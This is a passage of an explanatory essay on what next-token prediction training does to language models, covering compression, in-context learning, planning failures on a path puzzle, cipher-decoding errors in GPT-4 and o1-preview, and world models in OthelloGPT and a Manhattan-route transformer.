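In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing need not stop improving at the level of the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer could produce the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. To predict what follows "8633", a model must find the factors, which is harder than multiplying. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product.

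He also gives less mathematical examples. To predict a write-up of an experiment, a model has to work out the results in advance, although the scientists had already seen them when they wrote it. It has to predict each token with a limited amount of computation, even when a careful writer may have spent days on the page. Predicting which mistake someone will make requires detailed knowledge of that person, who can make the mistake without knowing why.

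The conclusion about the objective is sound, since the loss would still fall if a model predicted human text better than any human could. Commenters under the post objected that the same is true of nearly any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. They also objected that the argument is about the training task, while the title is a claim about the models.

This second objection shows that the argument leaves open whether training will teach a model to factor, even though factoring would lower the loss. Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't manage it for large primes. A model that can't factor can still predict part of the list well. It has to guess the first factor, but once the correct one appears in the text, it can find the second by division. The objective rewards both skills, but division is much easier to learn.

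A good predictor does not necessarily write better than the people it predicts, because it also reproduces their mistakes, like those in the seven-year-old's exercise book.

### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can also be used to store text in a smaller file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called arithmetic coding. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a share equal to its probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.8, it might get the part from 0 to 0.8. The method then divides that part in the same way for the token after "Paris", so a full stop with a probability of 0.5 might get the part from 0 to 0.4. At the end of the text, it stores a binary number inside the final interval. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

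Specifying a narrower interval takes more binary digits, roughly −log₂ of its width. For the two tokens above, this is −log₂ 0.4, or 1.3 bits, which is also their total loss. The length of the file in bits therefore equals the total loss, apart from slight rounding, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

Some researchers link compression to intelligence, because compressing something well requires finding its regularities. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and in 2006 Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that large language models are now by far the most effective compressors of text.

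Delétang and colleagues tested whether this ability extends beyond text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight DeepMind model trained on websites, books and code, to compress pieces of photographs and speech recordings. In their full results, it reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, though their abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reduced the images to 58.5% at best, and FLAC, an audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Since Chinchilla was probably not trained on such data, it must have found regularities in the bytes it had just processed.

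The objective alone doesn't explain this result. A network with 3.2 million weights, trained with the same loss but only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its size, yet more than doubled the size of the images. This network was much smaller than Chinchilla and trained on much narrower data, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered more.

These figures also leave out the size of the model, which anyone decompressing the file needs. Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes and each dataset was one gigabyte, so the compressed file and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original. If the model's size didn't count, a program that simply contained the original file would be a perfect compressor. Chinchilla reduced Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, but Wikipedia was part of its training data, so it may have memorized some of that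 text. Its results on images and speech are better evidence that it can find patterns in new material.

In theory, an ideal predictor exists for any data that a computer program could generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed combining the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a text well, then Solomonoff's predictor has a total loss at most 1,000 bits higher than that program's, however long the text is. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains that no computer can calculate these predictions exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will eventually produce the text and which will run forever. Trained networks can at best approximate this ideal.

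### Learning from the prompt

Ordinary training can produce something similar on a smaller scale. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, consider a learner whose training texts come from many different sources. A source could be a type of document, or a rule for continuing a list of numbers, and the learner never finds out which source produced a text. They show that the predictor with the lowest average loss combines the sources:

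P(next | text so far) = Σ P(source | text so far) × P(next | source, text so far)

The probability of the next token is a sum over all the sources. Each term multiplies the probability of a source, given the text so far, by the probability that source would give the token. Sources that have predicted the text badly become less probable as the text gets longer, so the predictor adapts to each new text while its own weights stay the same.

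The training texts also determine which sources the predictor favours at the start. Most people would continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with 5. But the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, followed by 29. The best prediction is 5 if the training texts contained many more lists that count upwards than lists from this formula.

Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues give GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also fit.

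For example, suppose half of the training documents give a nationality after a name 90% of the time, and the other half do so only 10% of the time, usually giving an occupation instead. Before any examples, the probability that a nationality follows a name is 0.5. After two examples with nationalities, the probability that the text is of the first kind is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the probability that a nationality follows the next name is about 0.89. The predictor infers the task with the same calculation it uses to predict any other text.

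However, prompts like this are not typical documents. A biography that calls Einstein German would normally go on to mention physics, not Gandhi. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if each example gives enough evidence about the task to outweigh this mismatch. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, that the task is one of those underlying the training texts, and that the texts come from a simple kind of random process. In experiments with artificial text, they found that the ability to learn from prompts depended on each document having a hidden topic of this sort. They also found that larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, so two models can be equally good at the training objective but differ in ability.

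*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) uses a similar idea to explain some of the false statements that models present as fact. Someone who hears a woman draw her sword and shout "Heretics must die!" has to consider whether this is history, a fantasy story or a video game. A model often has little evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, so Kulveit and colleagues expect it to give some weight to continuations that would be true only in fiction.

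It is unclear how closely real models follow this theory. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a trained network reaches the ideal only if some setting of its weights produces the ideal predictions and training finds that setting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that networks have met both conditions in earlier experiments.

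Large language models may not predict as a Bayesian learner would. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research in which they broke a rule that such a learner must follow when the order of the examples carries no information. If the learner gives an outcome a probability of 70%, the next example may raise or lower that probability, but on average the learner must expect it to stay at 70%. Chedid adds that even if part of a network does the right sort of averaging, the network can still predict poorly because it has discarded information that the next token depends on or because its final stage uses that information badly.

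The best next-token predictor would learn new tasks from prompts if its training texts were varied enough. This kind of learning doesn't require a separate objective, so we can't deny that a model is capable of it just because the model was only trained to predict text.

### A plan that training can hide

Kulveit and colleagues draw on active inference, which extends the idea of the brain as a predictor from perception to action. The theory holds that a system with enough capacity can learn complex representations of the world by reducing prediction error alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which networks with enough capacity still failed.

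The task is to find a path through a set of numbered points. Several separate arms lead out from a starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. A small version might list these connections in random order:

61→9, 7→12, 30→44, 5→61, 12→30, 7→5

The start is 7 and the goal is 9, so the correct answer is "7, 5, 61, 9". The easy way to find it is to work backwards, because only 61 leads to 9, only 5 leads to 61, and only 7 leads to 5. The model then has to write the path in forward order.

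During training, the model receives the correct beginning of the answer each time it predicts the next number, a practice called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 61, its input already includes "7, 5", so it only needs to look up which number comes after 5 in the list. It can find 9 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

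Only the 5 requires a plan, because two arms lead out from 7. The later numbers could have helped the model learn to work backwards, but once the shortcut predicts them, they provide almost no training signal. The model then has to learn the whole backward search from a single number. When a model learns addition, getting one column right already lowers the loss, but here a search with one wrong step does no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. If each of five steps could work in ten ways, there would be 100,000 combinations to try.

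Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on up to 200,000 of these puzzles: a small transformer, a large version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different design. The networks learned the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size and shape, they did no better than choosing an arm at random, so they were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers forced a network to start down a randomly chosen arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, as one would expect if it had learned the shortcut.

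Two changes support this explanation. When the networks had to write the path backwards, starting from the goal, even those without any pretraining learned the task. The researchers also replaced the correct numbers that the networks see during training with a meaningless symbol, so they had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. In most cases this was too difficult for the networks to learn even the training puzzles, but in some of the easier cases they learned to solve new puzzles.

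This is consistent with the earlier theorems. A perfect next-token predictor for the task exists, but training didn't find it. Malach's theorem requires the intermediate steps to be in the text, and here the backward path doesn't appear before the first choice. A model that had learned to write out the backward path before answering would avoid the problem.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the original result as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is sufficient to learn any task. It is less clear how much the result matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on novels would learn how a resolution follows from a backstory, but not how to plan the backstory before introducing the conflict. They admit this would be hard to test. Ordinary text contains many more kinds of problem than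 their puzzles, some with the working shown. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside real language models.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun and others have made a different argument, that errors accumulate when a model continues its own output. Suppose each token has a small, independent probability ε of being wrong, and a single wrong token ruins the answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 200 tokens is correct only about 13% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is almost never correct.

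The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are often wrong. An answer can usually be written in many acceptable ways, so a different token isn't necessarily an error. A model can also correct a mistake a few lines later. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, the argument also assumes that the model predicts each token well when the text so far is correct. If so, another program, or the model itself, can check the answer and go back when something is wrong. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success and the checker always recognises a correct answer, 20 attempts will produce a correct answer about 94% of the time.

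Errors do sometimes build up. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete photographs one row at a time, its continuations looked plausible at first and got worse further along the row. The path-finding failure is different because the mistake comes at the first choice. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes that such a mistake can lead to further mistakes, since the model continues from its own wrong number.

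Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no amount of checking can recover a plan the model never learned is too strong for their own puzzle, where it is easy to check whether a path ends at the goal. With five arms, a model that picks one at random will succeed about once in five attempts, so trying again soon works. But if a problem required ten such choices in a row and gave no sign of success until the end, random guessing would succeed only about once in ten million attempts.

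## Traces of the training objective in what models get wrong

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their path puzzle so that prediction training would fail on it. The training objective may also affect the mistakes of models that people already use. We can test this by giving such a model a task with exactly one correct answer, such as reversing a list of words, and checking whether its wrong answers tend to resemble text that is common on the web.

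### Deriving errors from the training problem

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this the teleological approach, after *telos*, the Greek word for a goal. ("Autoregression" here means next-token prediction.) Biologists and cognitive scientists often reason this way, working out what an animal should be good at from the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, so they should have excellent spatial memory. In spatial memory experiments, they do outperform scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried seeds.

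Language models are neural networks, which learn from statistics, and they are trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from these facts. Models should do better at tasks that appear often in web text than at equally simple but rarer ones, because training provides fewer examples of the rarer tasks and little reward for improving at them. Models should also do better when the correct answer is likely text. A likely input should help too, but less, because it matters only when the model needs experience with that particular input.

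Each prediction says that one thing is harder than another for a model, not that the model can't do it.

### One cipher, step by step

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". To decode "bjy", you count back 13 places from each letter and get "owl", regardless of how likely someone is to mention an owl.

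It can make a difference to a system that works with probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A system that has fully mastered the cipher knows that "own" never produces "bjy", so it answers "owl" however odd the sentence. But suppose the system is slightly unsure of the cipher, and "bjy" comes after "Are they now building a bridge of their". It gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word was "owl" and 0.01 if the word was "own", but it considers "own" 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that position. The products for "own" and "owl" are then in the ratio 10 to 0.9, and the system gives "own" a probability of about 92%. I.e. a small doubt about the cipher is enough for the sentence to override the code. The figures are invented, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that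 their behaviour should resemble that of a system that did.

GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded the sentence about the bridge, ending it with "own" instead of "owl". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". It wrote the expected word more often than the correct one in sentences altered this way.

The less a model has learned about a cipher, the more its answer should depend on what text is likely in general. With a shift of 10, which is rare, GPT-4 sometimes returned famous lines that had nothing to do with the encoded text. A sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper came out as "To be or not to be". General likelihood doesn't explain other errors, such as when GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", which is a much rarer word but a likely one after instructions about decoding a cipher.

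### Likely answers and common tasks

To test the predictions more systematically, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" All three sets look like gibberish when encoded, and all are decoded the same way.

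For the other prediction, they compared common and rare versions of the same task. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores from 2023.

| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Answer is shuffled words: 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Shuffled words: 28% |
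| Translate English into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. In one large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of Pig Latin that used "-way" for this and 8 that used "-hay".

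In a control task, GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that it didn't do worse in reverse alphabetical order simply because going backwards is harder. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places provides another control, because shifting twice restores the original text, which makes encoding and decoding the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences correctly 51% of the time and encoded them correctly only 21% of the time. It did better when the output was English than when it was gibberish, so the likelihood of the output seems to matter more than that of the input. In most tasks, unlikely inputs reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception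 was recalling birthdays, where GPT-4 scored 99% for the most often mentioned people and 23% for the least, but a birthday has to be memorized because it can't be worked out from a name.

GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents, but outsiders can't check this.

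GPT-4's accuracy on individual words also fell by less than the scores suggest, because one mistake makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If a sentence has ten words and the mistakes are independent, a fall from 51% to 13% of sentences correct corresponds to a fall from about 93% to 82% of words correct.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports the same kinds of effect across five models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, so the effects aren't peculiar to one company's training. It is less clear how much of them comes from the objective itself. A network rewarded for each correctly decoded letter, and never trained to predict text, would presumably also do badly with shifts it had hardly practised. The preference for "own" over "owl" is better evidence of the objective's influence, because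 nothing in the training of a network that had only decoded random letters would favour either word. Developers had also fine-tuned these models, and McCoy and colleagues left the effects of instruction tuning for later work. They assume that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer.

### A model trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. If the errors come from next-word prediction, this additional training might remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their test on the new model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

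o1-preview was much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On shift ciphers, it scored 92% when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. The lower score was about what GPT-4 had achieved on the most likely answers.

Task frequency mattered much less. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions, though its scores were often too close to 100% to show much difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1-preview had to compare later letters, it sorted the list much better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On shift ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were ordinary sentences, but worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the answers were unlikely.

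OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but disclosed its length, which provides a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the likelihood of the answer, the model tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to join the second letters of a list of words than to join the first letters, even though its accuracy on the two tasks was 99.9% and 100%. A rare task can therefore be harder for a model even when its accuracy is nearly the same as on the common one. In three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, however, the model used almost the same number of tokens for both.

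The extra tokens may be reasonable. Most messages make sense, so a person who decoded one and got "Are their jungle of dogs" would have good reason to check the working again. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors, though they could only speculate because OpenAI had not published how o1 works. o1 may favour likely text when it writes each step of a chain of thought, as other language models do. If it also chooses between several chains, it may prefer one that ends in a plausible answer.

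A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no direct repeat of this test on newer models. The percentages above therefore apply only to older models and don't show how often the best models of 2026 make such mistakes. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), one of two more recent papers on related questions, tests a method for generating better instructions, which helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones. The method also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting, so these models had evidently not mastered the task.

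Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet the letters had been shifted. A random string gives no evidence for any of the 26 options, including no shift at all, but each model clearly preferred some of them. One version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because Julius Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3. The experiment measures these preferences separately from decoding ability, but it doesn't show whether much larger models have them.

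### Whether such errors count against an ability

Sceptics often use errors like these to argue that a model lacks an ability it seems to have. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to wonder whether the student had memorised the questions. They set out the argument, which they call the robustness strategy, in three steps:

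1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The argument from models' errors depends on what a model does, unlike the argument that training on text rules out understanding. Results on shift ciphers fit it well. When simply asked for an answer, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Anyone who could count along the alphabet could decode all three. The best explanation is that GPT-4 had learned the common shifts separately, perhaps partly by memorising the coded forms of frequent words.

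Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence, but they think sceptics draw conclusions from them too quickly. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which also depends on conditions such as attention and memory. For example, language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this mistake to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking, because the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry".

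This reply needs independent evidence, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any failure. Splitting words into tokens does not explain the cipher failures well. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. They also matched the likely and unlikely sentences for length in tokens.

Asking GPT-4 to work step by step substantially improved its decoding of shift ciphers, so its first scores understated what it could do, although it still did better with common shifts and likely sentences. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Mentioning temperature may have helped it use a general method, or recall memorised pairs of temperatures. McCoy and colleagues used unusual numbers to make memorisation less likely,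 but couldn't rule it out.

Humans also make systematic mistakes, and we don't usually conclude that they can't think. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it should have been Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues see something similar in how models handle an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger the usual answer too quickly.

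The comparison with people fits some of the cipher errors but not others. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also write "own" for "owl", because experiments show that readers often mentally correct an implausible sentence. But they expect people to do much better than GPT-4 at applying the same method to different shifts. They didn't test any people, so this is a guess, though it is hard to imagine someone who can usually shift letters by one or three places but almost never by two.

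A fair test also has to differ from the training data by the right amount. If an experimenter changes only the names in a well-known story about false beliefs, a model might still answer from memory. If the new story is very different, it may require other abilities. Grzankowski and colleagues think a sceptic should be able to say how much novelty is enough, and they note that people's results also depend on practice and on how a question is worded. Shift ciphers largely avoid this problem because the rule defines the variations. There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method works for all of them. Nobody has a comparable rule that generates every fair test of understanding what other people believe.

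It also matters how narrowly we define the ability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they discover that a belief of theirs is wrong, but it is debatable whether a system without that discomfort could have beliefs. The ability to decode ciphers is easier to define. GPT-4 could partially decode a few common shifts but, without working step by step, had hardly any ability to decode shifts in general. It wasn't just recalling whole sentences, since it correctly decoded 13% of the shuffled ones, which almost certainly appeared nowhere in its training data. McCoy and colleagues remark that their approach can make models look more impressive as well as less, because it is remarkable that a system for predicting the next word can decode a cipher at all.

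## What prediction training builds inside a model

GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers give clues about how it decodes them, but different mechanisms could produce the same mistakes. Researchers with access to a network can get more direct evidence by recording its internal calculations and changing them while it runs. They have used both methods to test whether a network trained only to predict sequences can contain a model of the world, a possibility that Bender, Gebru and colleagues denied.

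### Probes and interventions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets each layer use what the network has computed at earlier positions. The final activations determine the probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. To test whether a network keeps track of where a story is set, researchers could run it on thousands of stories set in Paris or Rome, record the activations, and train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about the city. But the network may not use this information, and a powerful probe may infer the city from traces of the words in the activations. One check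 is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and see how much less accurate that probe is.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes from Paris to Rome, then let the network continue the text. If the continuation mentions the Colosseum rather than the Eiffel Tower, the information was affecting the network's output.

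According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. A good probe is enough to show that a network has such a representation. A stricter definition also requires the network to use the representation to produce its output, and showing this requires intervening on the representation.

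### A board inside a predictor of moves

The best-known experiment uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which can change many times during a game.

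Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player put a disc, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games.

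They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while probes of an untrained network misclassified about a quarter.

These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). OthelloGPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. To work out the disc's colour, a probe has to combine that with whose turn it is. This is an "exclusive or", which a single weighted sum can't calculate. Linear probes worked when they were trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

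To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for these positions, because they never occurred in its training data.

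In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

These results are strong evidence that predicting symbols can produce a model of what the symbols are about. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language, because the moves of an Othello game determine exactly where every disc is, while a novel leaves most of its world undescribed. Bender and Koller could also reply that OthelloGPT can't connect its squares with a real board, just as their octopus can't connect the word "rope" with a rope.

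### A map with impossible streets

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still have the rules of the game badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, the program's choice is legal in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. The paper also proves that a network would have the rules completely right if it always allowed exactly the legal next tokens.

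They therefore look at longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should recognise which continuations are legal in only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Some were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. They nearly always chose a legal turn, and probes could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. On new journeys, the transformer trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it treated them alike only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the transformer trained on random walks. The test is strict, since a single mismatch among 30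 sampled continuations counts as a failure.

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

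This matters when a driver has to make a detour. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network's map was also wrong, but it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of the turns.

The results for Othello are mixed. OthelloGPT treated openings that led to the same board alike 98% of the time and distinguished different boards almost perfectly. A second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, treated such openings alike 0% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of its moves with other legal moves, only 5% of its games stayed legal. Experts avoid many legal moves because they are bad, so their games reveal less about the rules. There were also only about 140,000 championship games, which may explain part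 of the difference.

OthelloGPT itself passed these tests, but other research has been less favourable. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) cites a study that found OthelloGPT's world model to be fragmented. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) cite evidence that such networks are especially unreliable at distinguishing boards with the same legal next moves, and they offer an explanation.

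### Three routes for the training signal

If a network only has to predict the next move, it is puzzling that it tracks discs that don't affect that move. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an ideal predictor of the next token could do without it. (A feature here is a quantity that a weighted sum of the activations can recover.)

To adjust the weights, training traces each prediction error back through the calculations that led to it. Suppose that after the tenth move, the colour of one particular disc makes no difference to which moves are legal. The network could still learn to represent that colour, because the training signal can take three routes:

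- Direct learning uses the error on the eleventh move, which the network is predicting at this point. The disc doesn't affect that move, so this error gives the network no reason to represent its colour.
- Pre-caching uses errors on later moves. When predicting the twentieth move, the network can read what it stored after the tenth, so storing the colour can be useful later.
- Circuit sharing occurs because the network uses the same weights at every position. If training improves the weights for tracking such discs late in the game, when they matter, the same weights will also track them early on.

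Rofin and colleagues prove that these contributions add up to the whole training signal for any chosen layer and position:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives the change in the loss L for a small change in each weight. To separate the parts, they calculate the gradient again with the signal blocked at the chosen activations. The direct part is what disappears from the error on the next token, and the pre-cached part is what disappears from the errors on later tokens. The shared part is what remains.

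They also trained networks with one or both of the indirect routes closed. Myopic training closes the pre-caching route by stopping errors at later positions from changing what the network computes at earlier ones. They closed the sharing route by giving the network separate weights for the early and late parts of each sequence.

In one artificial task, the network receives ten random letters and must then predict the letter that most often came after an A. For "B A C A C B A B C A", the answer is C. One method is to record, at each letter, whether the previous one was an A, and then count how often each letter followed an A. This record doesn't help predict the next random letter, but the network needs it later. Networks with ordinary training got the first answer right 99% of the time, compared with only 76% for myopic networks.

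Rofin and colleagues then trained their own Othello network on random games. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes were more accurate on useful squares than on useless ones in every layer. To find out why, they repeated the training with the same data in the same order and measured how much each route moved the network towards its final representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, with higher numbers for a stronger contribution.

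| Route | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no clear effect on useless squares, which the network learned mostly through shared weights and, to a lesser extent, through pre-caching. This helps explain why its board model is fragile. Two boards with the same legal moves often differ in discs that don't matter yet, and the training signal for those discs is weaker. The signal isn't zero, so probes can still recover those discs better than chance.

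The explanation fits the results well, but it is based on a single training run of a network smaller than OthelloGPT. To save computing time, the researchers measured only the 16 central squares, after every fourth move. The results also varied considerably during the game.

### Preparing for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term pre-caching and the method of myopic training. Earlier research had shown that a model's current activations can be used to partly predict later tokens. The paper describes a simpler explanation than planning, called breadcrumbs, in which the information a model computes to predict the next token is also useful for later ones. For example, recognising a detective story helps a model predict the next word and, without extra work, words several sentences later. In pre-caching, the model computes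 something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help with a later one.

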